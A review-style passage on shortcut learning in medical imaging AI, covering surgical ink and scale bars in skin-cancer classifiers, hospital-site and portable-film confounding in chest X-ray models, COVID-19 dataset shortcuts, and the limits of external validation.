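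Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, describe models that learn from clinical routine as looking over clinicians' shoulders. In one example, a doctor orders a test because she fears a serious condition, and the result is normal. The model still reports a high risk because she ordered the test, and she may depart from her usual care to find out why. They also see a use for a model of clinicians' actions. If it rates a patient as low risk and a separate model based on the scan rates the same patient as high risk, someone should review the case.

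They also note that such models perform well only if clinicians have already acted. This limits the concession that Badgeley and colleagues make for autonomous systems. When a screening programme invites everyone over a certain age, there is no doctor's suspicion for a model to detect, so a model trained on patients who had worried their doctors would lose part of its evidence.

Groenwold expects clinicians' recording habits to stay more stable if the model runs inside the record system, with its inputs hidden, than if clinicians fill in a score chart that lists them. But hiding the inputs is a problem for decision aids, because a radiologist who can't see them can't avoid double-counting evidence the model has already used.

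### Where the views are compatible

The three views partly answer different questions, and some researchers hold more than one. Luke Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist in Adelaide, co-wrote the warning about hidden subgroups, Badgeley's hip study and Seah's defence of comprehensive labelling. Someone can consistently believe that routine care leaves markers in every archive, that developers can stop a model from relying on the markers they know about, and that a clinician's suspicion is useful to someone who doesn't already share it.

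All three camps should agree about chest drains. Even someone who wants models to use any predictive feature has no reason to want a model that detects drains in an emergency department, because a drain usually means that a doctor has already found the pneumothorax.

### Four points of disagreement

**Whether measured accuracy comes from findings.** Those who blame particular datasets expect a well-built model to get most of its accuracy from findings. Those who blame hospital records assume, until someone has checked, that workflow may supply a large share. A matched test set, in which diseased and healthy patients have similar workflow markers, can help decide between these views. If the hypothetical patients were matched by type of machine, a model that used only the tag would fall from an AUC of 0.71 to 0.5, while one that used only the patch would stay at 0.80. The less accuracy falls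 on a matched set, the stronger the evidence that the model uses findings. Real results are harder to interpret because researchers can match only on what hospitals record, and healthy patients who resemble the sick ones may also have images that are harder to tell apart from theirs.

**Does external validation expose the problem?** If reliance on markers is specific to the training hospitals, accuracy should drop at a hospital that supplied no training data. Zech and colleagues expect a drop only where the routines differ. Their view would be stronger if a model kept its overall accuracy at a new hospital but lost it when researchers compared only patients with the same marker. It would be weaker if models known to rely on common markers regularly failed at new hospitals with similar routines. A drop alone is weak evidence, because hospitals also differ in their patients and labels.

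The best evidence that better data and newer models remove this confounding would be a current model that detects a disease equally well with and without the workflow marker, at a hospital that supplied no training data. The model should also pass this test for markers its developers never labelled. A performance gap that persists in current models, or returns when hospitals adopt a new device, would be evidence against this view. Seah and colleagues concede that their test images came from the same population as the training images, and that their program may have resisted shortcuts because it was so accurate at detecting pneumothorax. Diseases with subtle findings would be a harder test.

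A prediction built on clinicians' suspicion helps them if it makes their decisions more accurate, especially about patients they had not suspected, but not if it only repeats what they already knew or makes them more confident. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues propose that, at minimum, a model should outperform one trained only on clinicians' actions, and that the improvement should be shown to come from other data, such as the image itself. An autonomous model has no clinician to inform, so it should be judged by whether it finds disease in patients on whom no clinician has yet acted.

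## Rulers and surgical ink in skin photographs

In the best-known story about shortcuts in medical AI, a skin cancer program learned to treat rulers as a sign of cancer. The program is real, but the evidence about the rulers is much weaker. Esteva, Kuprel, Novoa and others at Stanford published the program in 2017. They trained a convolutional neural network on nearly 130,000 images from the internet and Stanford's own collections, and it identified skin cancers about as well as 21 dermatologists did.

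### Where the story comes from

Writers usually cite *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (Narla, Kuprel and colleagues, 2018). It is a three-page commentary on two letters about automated diagnosis and does not report an experiment. Three of its five authors, Kuprel, Novoa and Ko, had worked on the Stanford classifier.

In *The artificial brain as doctor*, a Dermatology Times interview from about 2018, dermatologist Roberto Novoa said that the algorithm was more likely to call a lesion cancer if the image contained a ruler, because "images in our dataset that have rulers are more likely to be malignant". He gave this as a small example of how bias in a dataset can affect results. He didn't say how many images contained rulers, how much a ruler raised the score, or whether anyone had removed a ruler and run the same image again.

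Outsiders can't check the story because the Stanford team never released its training or test images, as *Enhanced classifier training to improve precision of a convolutional neural network* points out. Novoa knew the program well and the explanation is plausible, but the story rests on a developer's remark.

A correlation between rulers and high scores would not prove that a program uses the rulers. If doctors mostly measure large lesions, and large lesions are more often malignant, a program that used only the lesion would still give higher scores to images with rulers. Erasing the rulers would not change its scores.

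Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, measured how often correlations mislead someone auditing a model. They trained small vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in words, on simple drawings where a feature such as a circle usually meant the answer was "negative". They then tested the models on drawings where the same feature usually went with "positive". Correlations between the feature and the model's answers gave the correct direction of the feature's influence only 18% of the time, compared with 92% for their own method, which uses the model's internal calculations.

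The most direct test is to change the mark, leave the lesion alone, and see whether the score moves.

### The same moles with and without ink

In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler and colleagues (2019) tested whether gentian violet, the purple ink surgeons use to mark skin, was associated with a commercial network's diagnostic performance. The network was approved as a medical device in Europe. Its developers had trained it on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images, which are magnified photographs of the skin.

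The researchers used 130 lesions, of which 107 were benign moles and 23 were melanomas. They imaged the same lesions with and without ink, then made a third set by cropping the pictures down to the lesion so that no ink remained. The percentages they report correspond to these counts:

| Images | Melanomas flagged (of 23) | Benign moles flagged (of 107) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
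| Ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

Surgical ink reduced the network's specificity from 84.1% to 45.8%. With ink, the network flagged one more melanoma and 41 more benign moles, so the proportion of flagged lesions that were melanomas fell from 22 of 39 to 23 of 81.

The AUC fell much less than the specificity, so someone who checked only the AUC would have missed most of the damage. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, and would not have changed if ink had raised every score by the same amount. Ink evidently raised the scores of both moles and melanomas, and moved some moles above some melanomas. The network flags any lesion that reaches a fixed score, so this general rise was enough to more than triple the false alarms.

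Heat maps also linked the blue markings to the false alarms, but they are weaker evidence than the paired images. *CAMEO* (2026), which describes a diagnostic system for skin conditions, reports that the system's heat maps consistently highlighted a ruler in the corner of images from HAM10000, a public dermoscopy collection. The paper attributes this to the heat-map method, which responds strongly to sharp, high-contrast edges. A ruler or a line of ink can therefore stand out on a heat map even if it hardly affects the diagnosis. Winkler and colleagues used a different heat-map method, which may not have this flaw, and their main result doesn't depend on the maps.

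The results for the cropped images are harder to interpret. If cropping had only undone the effect of the ink, the network should have flagged about 17 benign moles again, but it flagged only 3. Cropping also removes hair, surrounding skin and anything else near the lesion, and may make the lesion larger in the picture. Any of these changes could have caused the improvement.

The network still reached an AUC of 0.969 when no image contained ink, so its accuracy on these lesions came from something other than ink. The cropped images suggest that it came mostly from the lesion itself. A model can thus be good at recognising a disease and still make errors when a workflow marker is present. However, the sample was small and included only moles and melanomas, so the results provide little evidence about the many other growths that patients bring to a clinic.

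The experiment also doesn't measure how many false alarms ink would cause in practice. The researchers tested every lesion with ink, so the ink gave no information about which ones were harmless. In a clinic where doctors mark only the lesions that worry them, ink would be a real clue, and the network would raise fewer false alarms than it did here.

### Scale bars

Dermoscopic images often include a scale bar, a printed or digital ruler that shows the size of the lesion. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) tested a market-approved network trained on more than 150,000 images. They digitally added bars from several manufacturers to pictures of 130 lesions (107 moles and 23 melanomas) and compared the network's results with and without the bars.

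Four of the bars reduced specificity to between 0% and 43.9%. The network flagged all 107 benign moles with the worst bar and 60 with the least harmful of the four. Sensitivity did not change significantly, but the study included only 23 melanomas, too few to rule out a modest change.

This design isolates the mark better than the ink experiment did. Photographing a mole twice can slightly change the lighting or angle, but a digital overlay changes nothing else in the picture, so the difference in scores must come from the bar.

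The network seems to have reacted to how the scale bars looked rather than using them to measure lesions. Knowledge of size can't explain why it would flag every benign mole, including small ones. If it were measuring lesions, bars from different manufacturers should also have had similar effects, provided that they showed the same scale. Scale bars do contain useful medical information, since dermatologists consider a lesion's diameter when they assess it, and a photograph without a scale doesn't show whether a mole is 3 or 12 millimetres across. *GraphDerm* (2025) deliberately uses rulers to get this information, with one model to find the ruler and another to estimate the physical scale of the image.

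### Do the marks record suspicion?

The two experiments show that marks changed the scores, but not how the networks came to depend on the marks. Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink may have been more common in the melanoma images used for training, but those images were not public, so outside researchers could not check this.

There are other possible explanations. Some melanomas contain blue or violet areas, and a network trained without images of surgical ink might misclassify the ink as one of these areas. Networks can also give erratic results on unfamiliar images, and a scale bar from a manufacturer that was rare in the training data might have that effect. In either case, the network would depend on the mark but would not have learned anything about doctors.

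If the training data did link marks to cancer, the usual explanation is confounding by indication, meaning that doctors measure or mark the lesions they worry about. The direct evidence for this is poor, even though it sounds obviously right.

June Robinson and colleagues at Northwestern University surveyed medical students, medical residents and 12 dermatologists, some still in training, about rulers. Dermatology Times reports that 92% of the dermatologists (11 of 12) carried one. That figure doesn't show which lesions they measure. If dermatologists carry rulers more often than other doctors, a ruler may show that a specialist took the photograph. Specialists see patients whose lesions have already worried other doctors, so this could be another reason rulers are associated with cancer.

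Ink is more plausibly a workflow confounder than rulers are. Janizek and colleagues, who include dermatology researchers, say that dermatologists frequently use blue or purple marks to show which lesion to biopsy. Ink would then record a doctor's decision made before the diagnosis. But if every lesion in a collection were biopsied, harmless lesions would have ink beside them too, and ink would predict cancer only if doctors marked the worst-looking lesions more often.

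*Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* discusses a collection in which every lesion was a melanoma that needed surgery. The researchers kept the images with ink and thought the marks were probably less of a problem there than in a comparison of melanomas with moles. They acknowledge that doctors might outline thicker melanomas more often, but call this a "theoretical risk".

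Scale bars probably have more to do with equipment. If a camera or its software adds the bar, it appears whether or not the doctor is worried. The ruler that *CAMEO* describes recurs in the upper right corner of the HAM10000 images, whereas rulers placed by hand would probably vary more in position. A manufacturer's bar could still predict cancer if the clinics that bought its cameras saw more cancer, but it would then reflect a difference between sites rather than a doctor's suspicion.

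The size of a lesion also affects whether a ruler is visible. *OASIS* (Sizikova, Saharkhiz and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator of skin images built at the US Food and Drug Administration. The simulator adds rulers and colour calibration charts only to images of small lesions, because the researchers had seen that pattern in real images. A large lesion leaves little room for a ruler. If large lesions are more often malignant, this pattern would make rulers a sign of harmless lesions, the opposite of what Novoa observed.

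Coloured calibration patches predict harmless lesions in some public data. In one widely used collection from the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), the main public source of dermoscopic images, about half of the benign images contain such patches and none of the malignant ones do. This is probably because particular clinics or studies used the patches and contributed mostly benign images.

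*Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models* tested 129 algorithms from 64 teams on 8,238 skin images. Both pen marks and the institution that supplied the image affected accuracy, and the effects varied with the diagnosis.

On this evidence, ink plausibly indicates that a doctor found a lesion suspicious, manufacturers' scale bars seem more likely to reflect the equipment used, and the Stanford rulers could reflect either. To find out, researchers would need doctors in one clinic, all using the same camera, to record how worried they were about each lesion before anyone measured or marked it. They could then check whether the lesions that worried doctors more were more likely to be measured or marked.

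### Tests of newer models

Researchers have since extended the paired-image test to more kinds of mark. In *A Study of Artifacts on Melanoma Classification under Diffusion-Based Perturbations*, Jin and Ghassemi (2025) used an image generator to insert one artefact at a time into skin images, producing matching pictures with and without it. Using three public collections, they found that melanoma classifiers were more sensitive to ink, rulers and patches than to the other artefacts.

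They also trained classifiers on the lesion alone, the background alone and the whole image. The whole image worked best, so the background contained useful information. Some of that information may be legitimate, such as sun damage on the surrounding skin, but earlier work gives reason for suspicion. *CAMEO* cites an experiment by Bissoto and colleagues in which classifiers stayed accurate after the researchers removed the lesion from the images. The commercial network in the ink study, by contrast, did best when the images showed little except the lesion. Using the background may improve accuracy more on the public collections than on that study's 130 lesions.

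Melanoma classifiers also respond to the lesion itself. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) used generated images to vary one feature of a lesion at a time. The classifiers responded to changes in pigmentation, and still did after retraining and with a second training dataset.

Vision-language models are trained differently, on huge collections of images and text, but they can learn the same shortcut. Janizek and colleagues examined OpenFlamingo, a family of small open models from 2023. They combined a list of 20,000 common English words with terms from dermatology. A second model scored how well each word fitted each skin image, and the researchers used those scores to find a direction in OpenFlamingo's internal activity for each word. They then calculated how much a small step in that direction changed the probability of the answer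 "malignant".

Two of the terms that raised it were "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (spots of bleeding under the skin). The images that best matched these terms mostly showed blue or purple ink rather than tattoos or bleeding.

To test this, the researchers generated pictures of bare skin with no lesion and added four purple dots. The dots raised the probability the model gave to "malignant". On dark skin this happened whether or not the prompt included example images with their diagnoses, but on light skin it happened only without the examples. The same model can therefore be affected by ink under one prompt and not under another, without any retraining. The researchers suggest that ink may have been distributed differently across skin types in the example images, but they did not establish the cause.

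The larger of the two models they examined also gave lower probabilities of malignancy when the background was a face or scalp. Body site is a fact about the patient rather than a workflow marker, but a model that underestimates the risk of lesions on the face could miss cancers there. On chest X-rays, one of the top-ranked concepts was "wiring", which matched pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads. Janizek and colleagues interpret these as signs that a doctor suspected illness, though a pacemaker is better described as evidence of treatment.

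OpenFlamingo is far weaker than today's commercial models, and the word-ranking method doesn't work on them because it needs access to a model's internal calculations. The dot test needs only a model's answers, so anyone could run a version of it on a commercial model. The test would be more informative on pictures of real moles, since a model's response to ink on bare skin doesn't show how much ink would change its assessment of a lesion.

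Researchers disagree about how well retraining can remove these effects. *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021) reports that two methods reasonably mitigated the bias from surgical marks and rulers. *Testing concept-level audits* cites a study of seven artefacts, which concluded that current methods do not remove this kind of bias.

Better public data should at least make the cause easier to study. In *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, Stoecker and Stanley (2026) outlined the ink, rulers, hair and dark borders in the ISIC 2019 images, partly by hand. They intend the outlines to help developers build models that artefacts do not mislead, but researchers could also use them to count how often ink and rulers appear beside melanomas and beside harmless moles.

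## Hospital site and portable X-ray tags: does testing at another hospital expose the problem?

Surgical ink covers a small part of a photograph, so researchers can take a second picture without it. But a hospital's scanners, side markers and image processing affect the whole X-ray, and researchers can't simply erase those effects. They usually check whether a model relies on features specific to one hospital through external validation, which means testing it at a hospital that supplied none of its training data.

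In 2018 Zech and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind. They used 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the NIH, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from Indiana University's network. Pneumonia labels appeared on 1.2% of the NIH images, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

Sicker patients explain part of that gap. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable films of inpatients too unstable to travel to the X-ray department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The labels also differed, because the software that labelled the Mount Sinai reports counted pneumonia as present whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, a looser rule than the other two archives used. A model that could identify an image's hospital could therefore use it as a clue to both the patient's condition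 and the labelling rule.

The researchers trained the same type of network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both. These are the AUCs for pneumonia:

| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

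Each single-hospital model did significantly worse at the other's hospital, but not in Indiana. The pooled model fell from 0.931 on new images from its own two hospitals to 0.815 in Indiana. That looks like a failure in Indiana, yet 0.815 was the best result any of the three models achieved there. (Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the ranking of the three is uncertain.)

The 0.931 is odd because pooling barely changed how well the model could tell which patients at a given hospital had pneumonia. At Mount Sinai, the pooled model scored 0.805 and the model trained on that hospital alone scored 0.802. At the NIH, the scores were 0.733 and 0.750.

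### Why the combined score was so high

Suppose a program ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai image the same high score and every NIH image the same low one. Let *a* be the share of pneumonia cases that come from Mount Sinai, and *b* the share of cases without pneumonia that come from the NIH. Suppose we then randomly pick one case with pneumonia and one without.

The program ranks the pair correctly if the pneumonia case is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH, which has probability *ab*. If both come from the same hospital, the scores tie, and a tie counts as half. So:

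AUC = ab + ½ [a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b] = (a + b) / 2

Mount Sinai supplied 14,515 of the 15,868 pneumonia cases, so *a* is 0.915. The NIH supplied 110,767 of the 138,648 other images, so *b* is 0.799. The mean is 0.857. Zech and colleagues did the same calculation on their test images, where the mix was slightly different, and got 0.861. A program that used only the name of the hospital would have scored higher on the two hospitals' combined images than either single-hospital model scored on images from its own hospital.

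By the same arithmetic, the pooled model must have ranked about 98% of pairs from different hospitals correctly to reach 0.931 overall. Those pairs make up about three-quarters of the total. When both patients came from the same hospital, so that identifying the hospital couldn't help, the model ranked only roughly 80% of pairs correctly at Mount Sinai and 73% at the NIH. It may have ranked some of the cross-hospital pairs correctly from the appearance of the lungs, since Mount Sinai's patients were probably sicker.

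Combining test images from several hospitals can inflate a model's AUC. The model trained only on Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.862 on the combined test images, higher than at either hospital separately, although it could not have learned from its training images that pneumonia was rare at the NIH. It must have tended to give Mount Sinai images higher scores, perhaps because those patients looked sicker. A combined AUC can therefore be a poor measure of how well a model works at any one hospital.

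### Recognising the hospital and the ward

A network can use the hospital as a clue only if it can tell which hospital an image came from. Zech and colleagues trained a network to do this, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images, 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai and 737 of 771 from Indiana. The metal side markers were a strong clue, but the network could identify the hospital without them. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

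Another network sorted Mount Sinai's portable X-rays by department, correctly classifying all 5,805 test images from the inpatient wards and all 449 from the emergency department. The researchers later found that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the archive stored the emergency images with light and dark reversed, which they noticed only when they looked through the images by hand.

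Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), which is one reason the researchers distrust even models built for a single hospital. But about 93% of the portable films came from the wards, so even a network that recognised the department perfectly would gain almost nothing from it. By the formula above, ranking patients by department alone gives an AUC of only 0.51. The gain would be larger at a hospital that used one machine for intensive care and another for outpatients.

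### Changing only the prevalence

To test whether the difference in prevalence was responsible, Zech and colleagues built five artificial datasets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. In every dataset, the overall prevalence of pneumonia was 5%, with equal rates for men and women. By design, the datasets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. The column for hospital alone comes from the formula, and the last two columns are the paper's measurements.

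| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC from hospital alone | Internal AUC | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia was equally common at each hospital, so that knowing the hospital didn't help predict it, the internal and external AUCs were almost the same. As the difference in prevalence grew, the internal AUC rose, whichever hospital had more pneumonia. This is better evidence than the first comparison because the researchers set the prevalence themselves, so differences in labelling or patients can't easily explain the rise.

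The fall in Indiana, from 0.732 to 0.641, is less certain. With only 39 pneumonia cases, the 95% confidence intervals for the two figures overlap (0.645 to 0.819 and 0.552 to 0.730). The fall might also have come from a narrower range of pneumonia in the training data, since 99% of the pneumonia cases in the most extreme datasets came from one hospital. Still, all four unbalanced models did worse in Indiana than the balanced one.

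### What is known about the portable tag

The claim that pneumonia models use the PORTABLE tag has much weaker support, largely from heat maps in Zech's essay, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* On one film of an enlarged heart, the map highlighted the heart, the tag and the side marker. On a standard film of another enlarged heart, the area around the side marker lowered the estimate. In one case of pneumonia, the map gave a suspicious patch of lung a large negative weight and the tag a positive one, and the network still ranked the image above 88% of the others.

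Zech thought the network relied on such clues more for pneumonia than for enlarged hearts, probably because pneumonia is harder to see. But these are a few chosen images, and lettering, like a ruler, can make a heat map misleading. As the essay acknowledges, the NIH archive didn't record which films were portable, so Zech couldn't measure the effect there. The Mount Sinai records included this information for most images, but the 2018 paper doesn't compare the pneumonia model's scores on portable and standard films. It says only that a network "could potentially learn" to give portable films a higher probability.

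Later researchers have mostly studied the projection, which many archives do record. Projection is a reasonable substitute for the tag because bedside films are normally AP (front to back), though some AP films come from patients who were not in bed.

Janizek, Erion and DeGrave (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, trained a pneumonia model on Stanford's CheXpert archive. They then used a second, small network to predict the projection from the model's pneumonia score alone, and it did clearly better than chance. It could not predict sex from the score, although another network could identify sex almost perfectly from the image. The pneumonia model apparently had access to both, but its output was related only to the projection.

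That alone doesn't prove a shortcut, because pneumonia labels were more common on one projection than on the other, so even a perfect detector's scores would differ between them. The researchers therefore retrained the model with a penalty whenever the second network could infer the projection from the model's score. The AUC at Stanford fell from 0.791 to 0.747, while the AUC on images from the Boston hospital behind MIMIC-CXR rose from 0.703 to 0.739. We would expect this pattern if the projection had been helping at Stanford and hurting in Boston. The evidence is not conclusive, however, because the researchers tried three other ways of controlling for projection, and one raised the Boston AUC only to 0.715 while the other two lowered it.

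In the Stanford archive, 2.1% of the AP films had a pneumonia label, compared with 3.9% of the standard PA films. This is the reverse of what Zech expected, which was that portable films would go with pneumonia at other hospitals too, because doctors order them for much the same reasons everywhere. Janizek and colleagues don't explain the reversal. One reason may be that the archive's creators meant the label for images where infection seemed to be the main diagnosis, and very ill patients often have several other reasons for a cloudy lung. In the NIH archive, by contrast, Yayan found that AP films had much higher odds of a consolidation label. A bedside film may well indicate a sicker patient in both archives, but some labels are more common on bedside films and others are less common.

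Other work on the NIH images fits Zech's account better. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022) describes an automatic method for finding the kinds of image that a model gets wrong. For several conditions, AP images tended to be hard for the model when the patient was healthy and easy when the patient was ill. This pattern would be expected if the model gave AP images higher scores. For fluid around the lungs, however, the method identified AP images as hard when the patient was ill.

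Commercial products still do worse on portable (bedside) films. In September 2026, *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* compared two vendors' programs, using CT scans as the reference. The first program's specificity for airspace disease (lung filled with fluid or other material) was 94.8% on standard films and 82.1% on portable films. The second program's was 94.4% and 86.1%. Per 100 patients without the condition, the first program would raise about 18 false alarms on portable films instead of 5 on standard films, and the second about 14 instead of 6.

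The second program's sensitivity for fluid around the lungs fell from 72.3% on standard films to 44.7% on portable ones. If it had simply raised its estimate for every portable film, it would have produced the extra false alarms but missed fewer sick patients. Portable films are harder to read, which could account for both kinds of error.

None of these studies measures the effect of the tag alone. That would require adding the word PORTABLE to standard films, or removing it from bedside ones, and comparing the scores, as Winkler and colleagues did with scale bars on skin images. The evidence so far supports a link between projection and some models' scores, but does not show how much of that link comes from the printed word, the geometry of the image or the patient's condition.

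### COVID-19 models and their sources

Researchers have done this kind of experiment with other markers in models meant to detect COVID-19. Early in the pandemic, several teams took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and those of uninfected patients from another. Any consistent difference between the collections then predicted the disease perfectly.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt models of this type. They used 408 positive X-rays from an online repository, gathered from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and negative X-rays from the NIH archive. The models did very well on new images from the same two sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spain.

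In an account of the research published by Clinical Lab Products, Janizek calls this "worst-case confounding" and says that the usual methods for weakening a spurious link don't work when the link is perfect. If the NIH archive contains no infected patients, no training example would penalise a model for equating "not from the NIH" with COVID-19.

The researchers then tried a better design, with positive and negative images from the same region of Spain. Models trained on these images also did well on internal tests and poorly on the other dataset. The positive and negative images still came from different years, and the negative ones came from a single hospital while the positive ones came from several.

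DeGrave and colleagues also checked other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks did no better. Counting an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 did not help either, so the models were not failing only on infected patients with normal-looking lungs.

The most direct evidence came from editing the images. In one pair, the researchers swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, multiplying the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top edge of the image, where they tended to appear in positive images, also raised the score. Although these are only a few examples, they show that the markers and the position of the body changed the output.

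The researchers conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. Their tests showed that half of it disappeared at the new hospitals, and they argue that shortcuts could explain some of the rest, because networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the X-ray projection there. That argument is plausible, but they didn't measure how much of the remaining accuracy came from such cues.

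These failures reflect how people assembled the data more than they reflect clinical routine. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a 2023 study, tested whether image sharpness or contrast alone could separate positive from negative cases in four COVID-19 collections. They could in COVIDx, an early collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in the other three, which medical professionals curated. That supports the view that better datasets remove some shortcuts, though the result covers only sharpness and contrast. The early models probably did little harm to patients. DeGrave told Clinical Lab Products that clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", although several hospitals had installed at least one of the models, possibly just for research.

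### When a second hospital makes a model worse

An obvious response to a failed external test is to add the new hospital's images to the training data. Compton, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *When More is Less* (2023), using four public archives: CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR, the NIH images and PadChest, from Spain. For each of nine labels and every ordered pair of archives, they trained one model on the first archive and another on both, then tested both models on each archive.

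They measured worst-group accuracy, which is the model's accuracy in whichever group it does worst. Two hospitals and two diagnoses make four groups, such as "diseased patients at hospital A". Unlike an average, this measure can't hide a group that the model consistently gets wrong.

Adding training images from the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 cases (43%), even though the researchers were testing at that same hospital. When they kept the total number of training images constant, accuracy fell in 51% of cases.

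The pattern of errors suggests that the models use the hospital as a shortcut. If disease is more common at hospital A than at hospital B, a model that relies on where an X-ray was taken will do better on A's diseased patients and B's healthy ones, and worse on A's healthy patients and B's diseased ones. Accuracy changed in just this way in 37 of the 47 cases. Learning more about the disease itself should not make a model worse at recognising healthy or diseased patients at either hospital.

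The extra images almost always improved worst-group accuracy for enlarged hearts, but seldom did for pneumonia. Compton and colleagues suggest that models rely less on clues to the hospital when a disease is easy to see, and Zech gave the same explanation for his heat maps. Both sets of models still performed poorly, with a median worst-group accuracy of 36% for enlarged hearts and 16% for pneumonia.

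Traces of the hospital are hard to remove because they are spread throughout the image. A network given only an 8-by-8-pixel patch from the centre of each image identified which of four archives the image came from 73% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. Models trained only to detect disease also encoded which hospital an image came from, even for hospitals that had supplied none of their training images.

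Balancing the data, by discarding images until disease was equally common at both hospitals, helped in 45 of the 47 cases where adding the second hospital's data had reduced performance. But the balanced model beat the model trained on one hospital in only 33 of them. Where the second hospital's data had helped, balancing often reduced performance, probably because it discarded data.

This experiment also shows how a developer can lose the benefit of an external test. Once a hospital's images are in the training data, a test there is no longer external, and using the hospital as a clue may raise the model's average score. Zech and colleagues had found that pooling raised the AUC on the combined test images. Compton's team looked at the groups separately and often found that pooling had worsened performance on one of them.

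### Site effects in recent experiments

*Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) finds the same traces in the public archives. It revives a 2011 exercise called "Name That Dataset", in which a program guesses which collection an image belongs to, and concludes that even large, carefully curated collections of chest X-rays differ in recognisable ways.

Rafferty and Rajan used only standard PA films, which removed the easiest clue to an image's source. A network still identified which of four archives an image came from almost perfectly, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.993. The hospitals therefore differ in more than how many patients they X-ray in bed.

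They also trained seven network designs on each archive to recognise five diseases or a normal film, and tested each trained model on the other three archives. When trained on MIMIC-CXR, one of the designs, DenseNet-161, had an average AUC of 0.879 on that archive and between 0.478 and 0.501 on the others. When trained on PadChest, it had an average AUC of 0.944 on that archive, 0.814 on the NIH images and 0.578 on MIMIC-CXR. At the cut-offs chosen on the original archive, most models flagged nearly every diseased patient at a new hospital, but also most of the healthy ones.

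Shortcuts are unlikely to explain all of this, since much older models scored about 0.7 when moved between hospitals. The archives also define their labels differently, and the two radiologists who checked a sample of CheXpert labels agreed with only about half of them. Luck seems to have played a part too. Two similar designs trained on CheXpert scored 0.880 and 0.543 on PadChest, and the researchers trained each design only once. The experiment is good evidence that accuracy in one archive doesn't guarantee accuracy in another, but it doesn't measure how much models depend on the hospital's identity.

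This study also used years-old convolutional network designs. The results show that the archives still contain strong site signals, which any new model trained on the archives could learn, but not how much the newest models use those signals.

### What a new hospital can reveal

A shortcut will still work at another hospital only if the model can detect the cue there and the cue is still associated with the disease.

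| Cue | Can a model detect it at a new hospital? | Does it still predict the disease? | Likely result of an external test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital's scanners or side markers | Often not | No reason to | Accuracy falls |
| Signs that an image came from a particular COVID-19 collection | Sometimes | No | Accuracy falls |
| Bedside projection | Yes | Usually, but not for pneumonia labels at Stanford | Accuracy may hold |
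| Chest drain | Yes | Yes, wherever doctors treat a collapsed lung with one | Accuracy may hold |

External validation is therefore good at exposing habits peculiar to the training hospitals but tends to miss those that hospitals share. DeGrave and colleagues provide evidence of this limitation, since networks trained to tell AP from PA films also distinguished them well at new hospitals.

Among the 1,000 hypothetical patients, a model that used both the white patch and the portable tag had an AUC of 0.87. At a second hospital with the same patients and the same routine, it would score 0.87 again, and the developers might conclude that it had passed. If they tested it only on portable films, or only on standard ones, the AUC would be 0.80 at either hospital, because the tag would be the same on every film and could not help distinguish patients with the disease from those without it. The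 developers could therefore detect the model's reliance on the tag by reporting results for each type of film, even though testing at the second hospital would not reveal it.

In *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025) made this sort of comparison within a single hospital. They used discharge summaries from earlier admissions to estimate each patient's risk before the X-ray, then compared patients with and without a disease who had almost the same estimated risk. The AUC fell from 0.879 to 0.722 for a collapsed lung and from 0.92 to 0.85 for fluid around the lungs. An external test might have missed this entirely if patients' histories predicted disease equally well at the second hospital.

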